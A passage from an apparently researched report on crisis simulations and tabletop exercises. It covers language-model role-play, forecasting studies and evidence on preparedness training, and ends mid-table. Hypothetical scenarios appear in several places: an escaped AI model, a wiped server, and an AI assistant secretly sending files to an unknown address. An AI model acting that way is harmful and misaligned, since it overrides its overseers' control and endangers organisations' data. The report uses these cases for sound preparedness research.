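The group's first simulation, of 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown, failed because the planners didn't trust it. Much of the real conversation would happen in private channels, so nobody could compare the simulation with it. The group then chose to simulate the annual graduation ceremony, which the planners knew well and the researchers could watch.

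The planners' objections improved each version of the simulation. When they saw 500 identical students walk to the exits, they asked about people with disabilities, narrow aisles, the volunteers who direct the crowd and the wording of the real announcement. A version with those details and 3,000 simulated people produced recordings that the planners considered good enough to train volunteers. The researchers then attended the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that they had left out family and friends, who made up more than half of those present. The worst congestion came from graduates looking for their relatives. The final version had 13,000 simulated people, including families. GPT-4.1 generated their destinations and their messages to each other, while ordinary software moved them around the stadium.

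The planners began to trust the simulation when its ordinary exit from the stadium took about 20 minutes, as the real one does every year. They then used it to compare changes to their plans for severe weather. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner reduced by 23% the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave. Moving the volunteers, which the planners had expected to help, made little difference. One planner suggested another exit behind the stage, but it was less effective in the simulation.

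The university adopted different procedures for different emergencies and new training for volunteers on guiding the crowd away from a localised threat. The new exit had the most impressive result, but it went to a feasibility review because it meant altering the stadium, and planners could act at once only on what they controlled.

Li and colleagues conclude that such simulations are most promising where a routine event can be observed, officials can change something that matters, and the results are expressed in practical units such as minutes. They doubt that national security strategy or online misinformation meets these conditions. An AI crisis mostly doesn't meet them either, but parts of one might. For example, an AI company has ordinary outages every month. Before simulating an escaped model, it could use those outages to check whether simulated staff take as long as real staff to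 reach the engineer on call.

Even then, a simulation that matches the crowd's behavior on an ordinary day gives limited evidence about an emergency. The planners trusted it for a bomb threat as well as a calm exit, but nobody has observed how this crowd behaves when it is frightened.

### Repeating a game with people

Researchers can also keep the human players and make the game short enough to repeat. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) recommends such "experimental wargames" for studying how AI advice might affect nuclear decisions. He contrasts them with Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and contributed to a change in US policy, but researchers can't tell from a single game which feature caused the exchange. In an experimental wargame, they simplify the rules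 so that they can run the game dozens or even hundreds of times, and they change one thing, such as whether players have an AI adviser.

They may well need hundreds. Suppose that an AI adviser raises the share of groups that escalate from 30% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

games with the adviser and 90 without. As two-hour committee meetings with 13 players, those 180 games would take 4,680 player hours, more than three times what RAND had spent on its whole series by October 2025. A half-hour game for two people would take 180.

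Running a game hundreds of times means simplifying it. A thirty-minute session leaves little time for unexpected developments, and ministers can seldom take part in the numbers required. Rautenbach points out that strict rules can leave room for creativity, as they do in chess. But they still exclude moves that nobody foresaw, so experimental wargames are better for testing a specific concern than for discovering new ones.

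### Combining automated runs with experts

Automated runs can suggest hypotheses. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a "simulate-then-validate" approach, in which researchers use the model to choose which hypotheses and designs are worth testing, and then test them on people. The paper also gives a strong reason not to skip the human tests. In a replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that people show the same effect. Large numbers of runs make this worse, because after 10,000 runs even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

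For the Friday exercise, the organisers could run the game 500 times, group the endings and read a few records from each group. They would discard endings that depend on an obvious mistake, such as an invented law. An expert panel could then spend an afternoon on the two or three branches that look plausible and damaging. The panel should start one turn before the branch, without knowing what the model did.

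The experts' choices can also correct the model's figures. Suppose the model plays 200 versions of the scenario and escalates in 46% of them. Human groups play 40 of these versions and escalate in 30%, while the model escalates in 50% of the same 40. The corrected estimate is

46% + (30% − 50%) = 26%.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this works because the model's average on the shared cases and its average on all cases estimate the same figure, so the model's bias cancels out. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used this method to bring the bias below 5% in opinion surveys. It got the best results by using 60% to 80% of the human answers for the correction and the rest to train the model.

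The correction requires the 40 versions to be chosen at random, but the organisers picked the panel's branches because they were alarming. If they also used the panel's decisions for the correction, they would measure the model's error in its strangest runs and apply it to the ordinary ones. They therefore need a few long human games on the selected branches and a larger number of short ones on versions drawn at random. Four human games would leave a standard error of about 23 points in the correction, and 40 would still leave about 7. The correction improves on the human results alone only if the model can predict which versions make people more likely to escalate.

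If the experts never take the step that led to a branch, the organisers should ask them why before concluding that the model was wrong. For the wiped server, the engineer might explain that two people have to approve any deletion, a rule that nobody thought to include in the scenario.

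## Whether simulated decisions predict real ones

Using human games to correct a model's figures works only if players decide roughly as they would in a real crisis. Too few AI crises have happened to check this directly. But researchers have checked it for strikes, takeovers and a dispute between two countries close to war by having people act out real conflicts without knowing how they ended.

### Students in other people's disputes

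Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. Students using their own judgement read about a real conflict, usually with the names changed, and picked the likeliest decision from a short list. Experts in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, did the same. Other participants, mostly students, acted the conflict out. In the sessions that Green ran, this worked as follows:

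1. Each player read a description of one role, and then a description of the conflict.
2. The players formed groups with one person in each role, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character.
3. They held meetings and private talks, usually for up to an hour, and could improvise if they stayed in character. In a nurses' pay dispute, groups that hadn't agreed after thirty minutes had to accept a mediator, to imitate a new employment law.
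4. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If time ran out, the players wrote down what they thought the group would have decided.

The first study covered six conflicts. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three and dropped one in which only one side took part. These are the combined results for the remaining eight:

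| Correct forecasts | Guessing | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand money from the government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
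| Managers of a steel company argue over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Role-playing was more accurate than both other methods in every conflict. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median estimate was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-players (40%).

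Even so, a single role-play was wrong almost four times in ten, so the ending of one wargame is weak evidence of what would really happen. The most common ending across groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts. In the eighth, the artists' protest, it was similar to the real ending but not the same. Running more groups would probably not have helped there, just as running a model more times doesn't remove its bias.

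### Why acting might work better than thinking

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, used nine conflicts to test the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

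One likely reason is that each side's decision depends on what the other side has just done. A person working alone to predict the nurses' dispute has to guess management's offer, the union's reply, and each later response. If each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right, all five guesses in a chain will be right only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. In a role-play, a player makes the offer and the others react to it, so nobody has to guess it. Green similarly argues that role-playing is more accurate because it is more realistic, and includes the complexity and emotion that a theoretical model leaves out.

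The conflict that Green dropped in 2005 complicates this explanation. In it, a pharmaceutical company's board decides what to do about one of the company's drugs, and nobody plays the customers or the regulator. Role-playing boards still chose the real decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for people using their own judgement and 84% for the game theorists. Perhaps having a job title and colleagues to argue with helps even without an opponent. That would be encouraging for RAND's committee exercises, which also have no opposing team, but it is only one case.

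### How far to trust these results

The 105 role-plays in the combined results cover only eight conflicts, so they provide less evidence than 105 separate cases would. If those eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for seven correct answers out of eight would run from about 47% to almost 100%. They weren't a random sample, because Green needed conflicts with enough public information to describe.

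In published comments on the first study, other researchers suggested that game theory suits some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that their concerns did not threaten the conclusion. He later tested their suggestion by choosing three new conflicts of kinds that game theorists had written about. The game theorists improved to 39% accuracy, but the role-players reached 63%. The experiments may not have tested game theory itself, because Green found no evidence that the experts had built formal models.

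Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, answers several objections from the paper's reviewers, who thought there were too few participants and too much variation in procedures between sessions. Armstrong replies that a handful of experts is enough when they are predicting other people's behaviour, and that varied procedures make it less likely that any one of them caused the result. He also considers whether Green might have picked conflicts that were unusually hard to judge, but finds that role-playing roughly halved errors in both the easier and the harder ones.

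Armstrong was not a neutral judge. He had supplied the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts, and he had told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. He discloses this and invites someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005, Green still knew of no comparable tests except his own and Armstrong's. The later studies are therefore useful extensions but not independent replications.

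Hindsight could also have biased the results, because Green and Armstrong wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, and their descriptions may have hinted at the outcomes. However, the students using their own judgement chose from the same lists and did little better than guessing, so only the role-players could have picked up any hints.

Applying the results to AI crises is harder. Students can play nurses and managers fairly well because most people understand a pay dispute. In the steel company's case, Green gave the leading roles in some groups to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers. These groups were about as accurate as the rest, which suggests that organisers don't always need senior players. But a student playing a regulator in the Friday exercise wouldn't know what the regulator is allowed to do. Green's students also had a list of the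 possible decisions in advance, and nobody can write one for an escaped model with much confidence.

### Predicting a person from a profile

If people can predict a decision by acting it out, a language model with a good enough persona might do the same at much lower cost. The largest test of this gave the models far more information than organisers would ever put in a persona. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins", which are language models that receive one real person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 measures, such as willingness to share a news article. They calculated accuracy as

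1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The correlation instead measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who give higher answers than other twins.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, just random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
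| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was not far above the 0.629 that random answers score. Twins given the 500 answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, as the difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' average answer was about as accurate as a survey of eight to ten people. The twins were also too rational, as experts said of the AI playing Russia.

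Earlier studies reported better results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind these twins, reported that they were 88% as accurate at predicting people's answers as people were at repeating their own. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises another study, in which models received transcripts of long interviews. By the same kind of measure, those twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, but only 0.66 in economic games, in which people make choices about money. The lower figure is probably the better guide for crisis exercises, because players make decisions rather than report opinions. Peng and colleagues also note that both earlier projects used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

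A more recent paper, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), tested models on personality questionnaires. Most models stayed close to what people in general would answer, and low average error was not evidence that they had captured an individual. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to play a typical minister instead of a particular one.

### Why a past crisis is a poor test

One way to test a simulation is to replay a crisis whose outcome is known, but the test is unreliable if the participants recognise the crisis. Green, who used human participants, could ask them whether they recognised the conflict and discard their forecasts if they did. A language model may have been trained on dozens of accounts of the same crisis, and changing the names may not hide it. Asking the model whether it recognises the story isn't a reliable check, because it may wrongly answer no.

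Memory can easily look like skill. Suppose a model remembers the outcome of 60% of the conflicts in a test and guesses the rest, with a 28% chance of being right each time. Its score would be

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 ≈ 71%,

which beats Green's role-players without any simulation of human behaviour. His eight conflicts would now make a particularly bad test, because the descriptions and outcomes have been public for two decades.

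Several impressive results come from testing models on events they could have learned about in training. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play the members of the committee that sets American interest rates. The simulated committee matched the real decision at 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%), but models available in late 2025 could have learned about those meetings in training. For comparison, a forecaster who predicted "no change" every time would have been right at nine of the 16.

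Le and colleagues are more open about the difficulty. As well as simulating the effects of policies, they tested whether models could tell which of 99 bills had become law. They averaged the accuracy on bills that passed and bills that failed, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| A model reads the bill | 0.80 |
| A simple rule asks only whether it is a US federal bill | 0.86 |
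| A model reads the bill and a list of earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several AI agents combine their analyses | 0.96 |

The last figure comes from models trained after 64% of the bills had been decided, and Le and colleagues warn against treating it as a controlled forecasting test. The briefing can also introduce hindsight. The researchers audited the lists of earlier events for 50 policies and found 229 events sourced from analyses published after the date of the bill.

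A fair test would use disputes that are still going on. Researchers could simulate a strike negotiation 100 times and record the results before the real dispute ends. They should also ask the same model for a direct forecast, to see whether the simulation improves on it. Suppose the strike goes ahead in 70 of the 100 simulations, while the model's direct forecast is 55%. If the real workers then strike, the squared error is (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 for the simulation and (1 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.20 for the direct forecast. After a hundred disputes, researchers could prefer the method with the lower average error. None of the AI studies described here has done this with negotiations.

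### Good forecasters can be poor actors

AI already does very well in tests of direct forecasting on future events. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions before the answers are available. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions from early 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

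Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in the summer round. This was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), whereas the professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking and beat a team of all 274 AI systems by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about a separate test, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

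However, forecasting decisions is different from simulating them. Suppose five ministers each have an independent 70% chance of wanting to delay an announcement. A good forecaster would assign each minister that 70% chance. An AI player that always makes the most likely choice will have all five favor delay, although five real ministers would do so in only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of cases. Each simulated choice is the best available guess, but the combined result is unusual. To simulate the ministers realistically, the model would have to choose the less likely option for each minister 30% of the time. A forecaster can also rely on how often similar governments have delayed, without knowing what the ministers would say to one another.

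In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) calls these two roles the "solver", which looks for the best move, and the "sampler", which should behave with the variety of real people. In his experiment, five AI agents bargained over a regulation for up to fifteen turns, and an authority decided whatever they left open. The agents reached no agreement in 314 of 315 runs. When American agencies negotiate rules with the affected parties, about a third of the proceedings end in full consensus. At that rate, fifteen simulated negotiations in a row would fail only (2/3)¹⁵ ≈ 0.2% of the time. Andric claims only that talks between people never all end the same way, not that the simulated talks should match the real rate.

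Letting the models reason before they answered didn't help, as all 135 of those runs ended without agreement, but it did make the failure harder to notice. In a scenario about electricity cuts, agents using DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two runs took the same course. An organiser who read a few of these records would probably find them lively and convincing. When the agents kept short structured notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in agreement, and nearly all did with some models, which Andric considers implausible too. The experiment didn't include the strongest current models, so it can't show how they would behave. It does show why organisers still need to check how a model's simulated meetings end, even if the model scores highly at solving problems or forecasting.

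Organisers with a question such as "will the company call the logistics firm within a day?" may therefore do better to ask a good forecasting system than to simulate the company. They would still have trouble checking the answer, because nobody can score a forecast about a break-in that never happens.

### When prediction doesn't matter, and when it does

RAND's organisers defend their exercises as a way to find gaps, not to predict decisions. An exercise can also be useful by drawing attention to an unlikely outcome. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which role-playing gave a 42% chance that the contract would be cancelled, compared with 12% from people's own judgement. Agreement was the more likely result under both methods, but only the role-plays gave the parties much reason to prepare for the cancellation that followed.

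This defence fails if the players make decisions that nobody would make in a real emergency. Suppose that in every session of the Friday exercise, the chief executive calls the logistics firm immediately, because being honest carries no risk in a meeting room. The company then practises a joint investigation with a grateful partner. If the real chief executive takes the lawyers' advice and says nothing until Monday, the staff will face a furious partner, a journalist who knows about the delay and a reporting deadline that is already running, without having rehearsed any of it. The decision the executives really make has to be among those that people rehearse, but the exercise doesn't have to predict which one it will be. Organisers can make this more likely by replaying the second turn as if the players had made the decision they were too embarrassed to choose.

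Exercise organisers can't rely on the players to tell them which decisions are realistic. Before a reorganisation of New Zealand's electricity market in 1999, the power company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of competing generators. The executives ignored the results because their behaviour in the game was so different from what they believed companies should and would do. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

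## Whether exercises make organisations better prepared: the studies

Contact Energy's role-play was accurate but did not help the company. Conversely, a company may rehearse an emergency that never comes and still cope better with a different one, because somebody noticed a missing phone number and added it to the plan. Whether exercises improve preparedness therefore needs separate evidence from whether they are accurate. Most of that evidence comes from hospitals, disaster agencies and cybersecurity training, since exercises about AI crises are still new.

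### What would count as evidence

Training researchers often use the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels of evidence: how participants reacted, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the organisation got better results. Each level is harder to measure than the one before but provides better evidence about the organisation's preparedness.

Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, used the model to sort 13 studies of exercises about treating and transporting casualties before they reach hospital. They added a level for performance during an exercise, which is more demanding than a written test but isn't yet behaviour at work. The examples here apply their levels to the Friday exercise:

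| Level | What evidence from the Friday exercise would look like | Studies that measured it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaction** | The players say the exercise was useful | 10 |
| **Learning** | In a test, they know who may shut down the model | 10 |
| **Performance in an exercise** | They reach that person quickly while playing | 8 |
| **Behaviour** | Months later, an engineer reports a strange log to the right person | 2 |
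| **Results** | In a real break-in, the company stops the model sooner and loses less data | 3 |

One study can appear in several rows, and the numbers reflect what researchers measured, not whether the exercise worked. The last row is weaker than it looks because only one of its three studies, about a bombing in Manchester, involved a real emergency. Another followed hospitals in Connecticut for two years and developed measures of their preparedness. The third described a Swedish course for 16 doctors, which led to more courses and further work on contingency plans.

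Prashanth and colleagues argue that an evaluation should fit the exercise's purpose, and that not every exercise needs evidence from the bottom of the table. That is reasonable for a session that teaches paramedics a rule for sorting casualties. But a ministry that says an exercise has made the country better prepared is making a claim about behaviour and results, which a satisfaction survey can't support.

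### Satisfaction and knowledge

Participants usually like exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a pandemic exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They answered at the end of the exercise, before any emergency had tested whether they were right.

There is also fairly good evidence that people learn from exercises, at least for a while. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, 65 of them from the United States. Immediately after exercises, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on a real response, so Skryabina's team could not say whether the gains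 last.

The benefit to organisations that these studies reported most often was finding gaps in plans or procedures. But *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, found that participants rated the exercises lowest on identifying key gaps. The difference may arise because organisers count every gap they find, while participants consider whether the exercise revealed the important ones.

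*What a disaster* reports a study in which 50 hospital staff took a knowledge test before a simulated disaster and were asked to repeat it afterwards. Nine of the 50 (18%) passed the first time, and 21 of the 42 who returned (50%) passed the second. Even if all eight missing people had failed, the pass rate would have risen to 42%. The published confidence interval for the first result, 16.1% to 19.9%, is much too narrow for 50 people and should run from about 10% to 31%, but the improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance.

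The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the staff had seen the questions before and the programme combined the exercise with other teaching. Half of those who took the second test still failed it.

A randomised trial with an untrained group would deal with the first two problems. Prashanth and colleagues found only one randomised trial, which compared virtual reality with traditional ways of teaching casualty sorting to 83 Thai paramedic students. It was also the only one of the 13 studies with a delayed test, given a week later. Such a trial can show which teaching method students remember better after a week, but not whether an ambulance service that rehearses performs better than one that doesn't.

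Reviewers have been asking for better evaluations for years. Beerens and Tehler (2016), in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation*, found that researchers often use exercises to study something else but seldom study how to evaluate the exercises themselves. They urged anyone who recommends an evaluation method to show the evidence for it. A 2023 review of 29 papers, *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, says that such exercises still need more rigorous evaluation. If so, its claim that they are an excellent tool beyond doubt is premature.

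### Cybersecurity exercises

Cybersecurity exercises are the closest established equivalent to exercises about AI incidents. Angafor, Yevseyeva and He (2020), in *Game‐based learning*, reviewed research on tabletop exercises for teams that respond to cyberattacks. They concluded that this training improves the teams' awareness, understanding, preparation and strategic decision-making.

A later review, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), found little that could support such conclusions. It screened 140 papers and kept 14. Six of these evaluated the exercise, but none of them reported using a specific research method. Three addressed how well participants or facilitators had done. Only one of the three went beyond unstructured impressions, by having observers score whether actions were timely, accurate, relevant, complete and worth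 their cost.

The two reviews share only two papers, so the second doesn't directly refute the first. But the shared papers give little support to the favourable view. In one, trainees and organisers discussed the exercise afterwards, and in the other, the researchers counted the trainees' actions and messages. Neither method could show that anyone made better decisions in a later attack.

Measurement has improved since then. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, studied 76 learners in 23 teams. The teams did exercises of about 90 minutes on a web platform that records the exact time of every action and email. Each exercise had up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious address. A statistical model could predict fairly well from the emails and activity logs which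 milestones a team would reach. Given one milestone that a team reached and one that a team missed, it would rate the first as more likely about 80% of the time.

The study explains why teams succeeded within an exercise, not what they learned from it. Most teams took part in four exercises over several weeks, but Borchers and colleagues did not examine whether those teams improved. Their method is still valuable because software can now measure how long a team takes to reach a correct decision, so researchers do not have to rely on an observer's notes.

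### Two exercises and a bombing

In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester used two exercises to try out a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff worked in real time through a simulated suicide bombing and shooting with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

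Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed health staff who had responded to this attack or to two attacks in London the same year. Of the 86 who answered, 79 had responded in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not, which gave the researchers a comparison group, although nobody had assigned people to the groups at random. These are some of the results:

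| | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Average rating of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |
| Average rating of their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Average rating of its external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The researchers compared the groups on 18 such measures, so about one should have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. This difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the 18 comparisons (18 × 0.001 = 0.018). People who had taken part in an exercise therefore felt better trained, but did not rate their own response or their organisation's clearly higher.

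The exercises may not have improved the response, or they may have helped everyone, including those who missed them. In interviews, participants said some colleagues who hadn't attended were glad to work beside people who had. The casualty plan also helped whole hospitals, because ambulance controllers didn't need to phone each one to ask how many patients it could take. If the benefits spread like this, comparing colleagues within a hospital will miss them, so researchers should compare hospitals that held an exercise with hospitals that didn't.

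The 21 interviews, 13 of them with people who had taken part, were more favourable than the survey. One interviewee had kept operating theatres free for head injuries because they had learned from the exercise that this saves lives. Another said that staff had found a problem with blood supplies during the exercise and solved it before the attack. A third doubted that managers would have trusted the new, still unfinished plan without the results from Socrates.

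Skryabina and colleagues relied on what people remembered up to seven months after the bombing, although such specific claims could be checked against hospital records. They call their findings "strong objective evidence", which is the wrong description for a study consisting of self-reports. Three of the five authors had worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England, the government agency involved in the exercises, though not on the teams that delivered them.

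In the study, only 5 of the 13 respondents who had attended Elsa, a tabletop exercise, said that it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates. However, Elsa was mainly for commanders and most respondents had worked in operational roles, so it may not have suited them. Among the eight people who had attended both, three credited Elsa and five credited Socrates, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

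### What experienced organisers recommend

Few effects of exercises have been measured, so designers often have to rely on experience. Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues (2024) collected experts' experience systematically in *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In the first round, 16 researchers and professionals named 40 features of exercises. After two more rounds, they had reached consensus on 29.

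The experts considered clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debriefing critically important. They agreed that realism and formal decision-making tools were not essential to a discussion-based exercise. They disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have, how actively the facilitator should take part, and how far to hold players accountable for their actions. Epstein, who co-wrote the study and ran the adjudication experiment described earlier, writes that the study appeared in a peer-reviewed safety journal in 2025.

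This advice reflects a consensus among practitioners, and nobody tested it by comparing how organisations later did after exercises with good and bad debriefings. The experts might all have learned the same untested habits, and people who facilitate exercises for a living may overestimate how much depends on the facilitator. A designer with no better evidence should probably still follow the advice, because clear objectives take little effort to set and people have no chance to agree on what to fix if there is no debriefing.

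Research on learning gives some support to the view on realism. According to a summary of Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, simple simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. Participants in Socrates, which also used the Emergo system, may have valued the exercise because they had to do their own jobs under time pressure, which doesn't require props such as fake blood. An organiser of the Friday exercise could similarly skip the imitation news broadcast and make the players find the logistics firm's night-time phone number.

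### What is missing for AI

Published accounts of AI crisis exercises mostly describe what players said and did. RAND has published the capabilities its committees asked for, but not whether the participants' agencies then acquired them or handled a later incident better. The surveys and interviews with Intelligence Rising players can show how they reacted and perhaps what they learned. Neither approach can show whether a government that has practised responding to an escaped AI model would respond faster to a real one.

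The evidence comparing AI-assisted exercises with conventional ones is weaker still. Neither the Snow Globe game nor the pilot of Anwar and Liu's AI-assisted card game had a comparison group that played without AI. Anwar and Liu defined success as a measurable gain between surveys taken before and after play, but the pilot could not show one. Lower cost is a sound reason for an organiser to switch to AI, but the organiser can't yet claim that participants will be equally well prepared.

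### Getting good at exercises

Sceptics object that repeated exercises mainly teach people to do well in exercises. After three exercises, players know that the first suspect is innocent, that the chief lawyer will be unreachable and that the facilitator likes questions about hospitals. They decide faster and the after-action reports improve, but when a real incident begins with a routine-looking email, that email may still go unread.

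Skryabina and colleagues describe the English health service's standards, which require a hospital to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. That comes to 11 exercises in three years. A hospital can meet this requirement without anyone improving, and there are signs that some don't, since organisers keep identifying the same lessons after exercises and real incidents.

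*Disaster exercises to prepare hospitals for Mass Casualty Incidents* (Verheul, Dückers and colleagues, 2018) examined whether such exercises contribute to preparedness or are "ritualism". It compared evaluation reports from exercises that Dutch hospitals' crisis teams held at two different times. This comparison can show whether a team stopped making a mistake in exercises, but not whether the improvement would carry over to a real incident, because both sets of reports come from exercises.

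Some of what people learn by repeating exercises is useful anyway. On the night of the Manchester attack, participants recognised colleagues from Socrates and knew what to expect from them. But that exercise, held two months earlier, had simulated a suicide bombing in the same city, which was an unusually close match. Staff who had rehearsed a chemical leak might have gained much less. Organisers of AI exercises can't count on such a close match, so they need to test people without warning, on an event that differs from the one they practised.

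### A trial that could answer the question

Such a test would be possible with 128 public agencies that use similar AI systems. The trial could run as follows:

1. Every agency receives the same plan for AI incidents, including who must be told about what.
2. The researchers assign half the agencies at random to a three-hour tabletop exercise. The others spend three hours reading through the plan with an outside expert, and get their exercise after the trial.
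3. Six months later, an unannounced message reaches each agency through an ordinary channel. For example, a supplier writes to the general inbox that the agency's AI assistant has been sending files to an unknown address. Only the head of the agency and one safety contact know that a test will happen that month.
4. The clock stops when somebody with authority to switch off the assistant has the essential facts. The safety contact then ends the test, before anyone disrupts a real service.
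5. Assessors who don't know which agencies held an exercise judge whether each escalation was correct.

The comparison group needs those three hours with an expert because careful reading can also uncover a missing phone number. If both groups do equally well, agencies could skip the role-playing. The delay matters because the Manchester exercises took place only two months before the attack, and one responder wondered whether the response would have gone as well after six months.

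An agency could score well by sending every odd email to its director. To detect this, the researchers should also send each agency a harmless message and count how many agencies escalate it.

The time taken to escalate a problem correctly is evidence about behaviour rather than results, so it doesn't show whether the director then makes a good decision. But nobody can decide to switch off a system before hearing about the problem, and escalation time is much easier to measure than the quality of a decision.

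Escalation times will vary widely, from perhaps twenty minutes to several days, so the researchers should compare their logarithms and set a limit, such as three days, for agencies that never escalate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

agencies per group. For half a standard deviation this gives 63, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises it to 64. If the natural logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 1.2, a difference that size would cut a typical time of six hours to 6 × *e*^(−0.6), or about 3.3 hours.

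### Coping with fewer agencies

RAND's series shows that running 64 exercises is manageable, but persuading 128 agencies to accept a surprise test would be harder. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise*, recruited 90 nurses from 30 healthcare institutions in one Chinese province. With 30 agencies, 15 in each group, the proposed trial could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation and would probably miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

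Testing more people at each agency adds less information than it seems to, because colleagues share a plan, a director and an inbox. If researchers test ten people at each of ten agencies, and colleagues' results have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 people provide only about as much information as 27 independent ones: 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27.

Measuring each agency more than once is a better way to save on numbers:

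| Design | Agencies needed per group |
|---|---|
| One test after six months | 64 |
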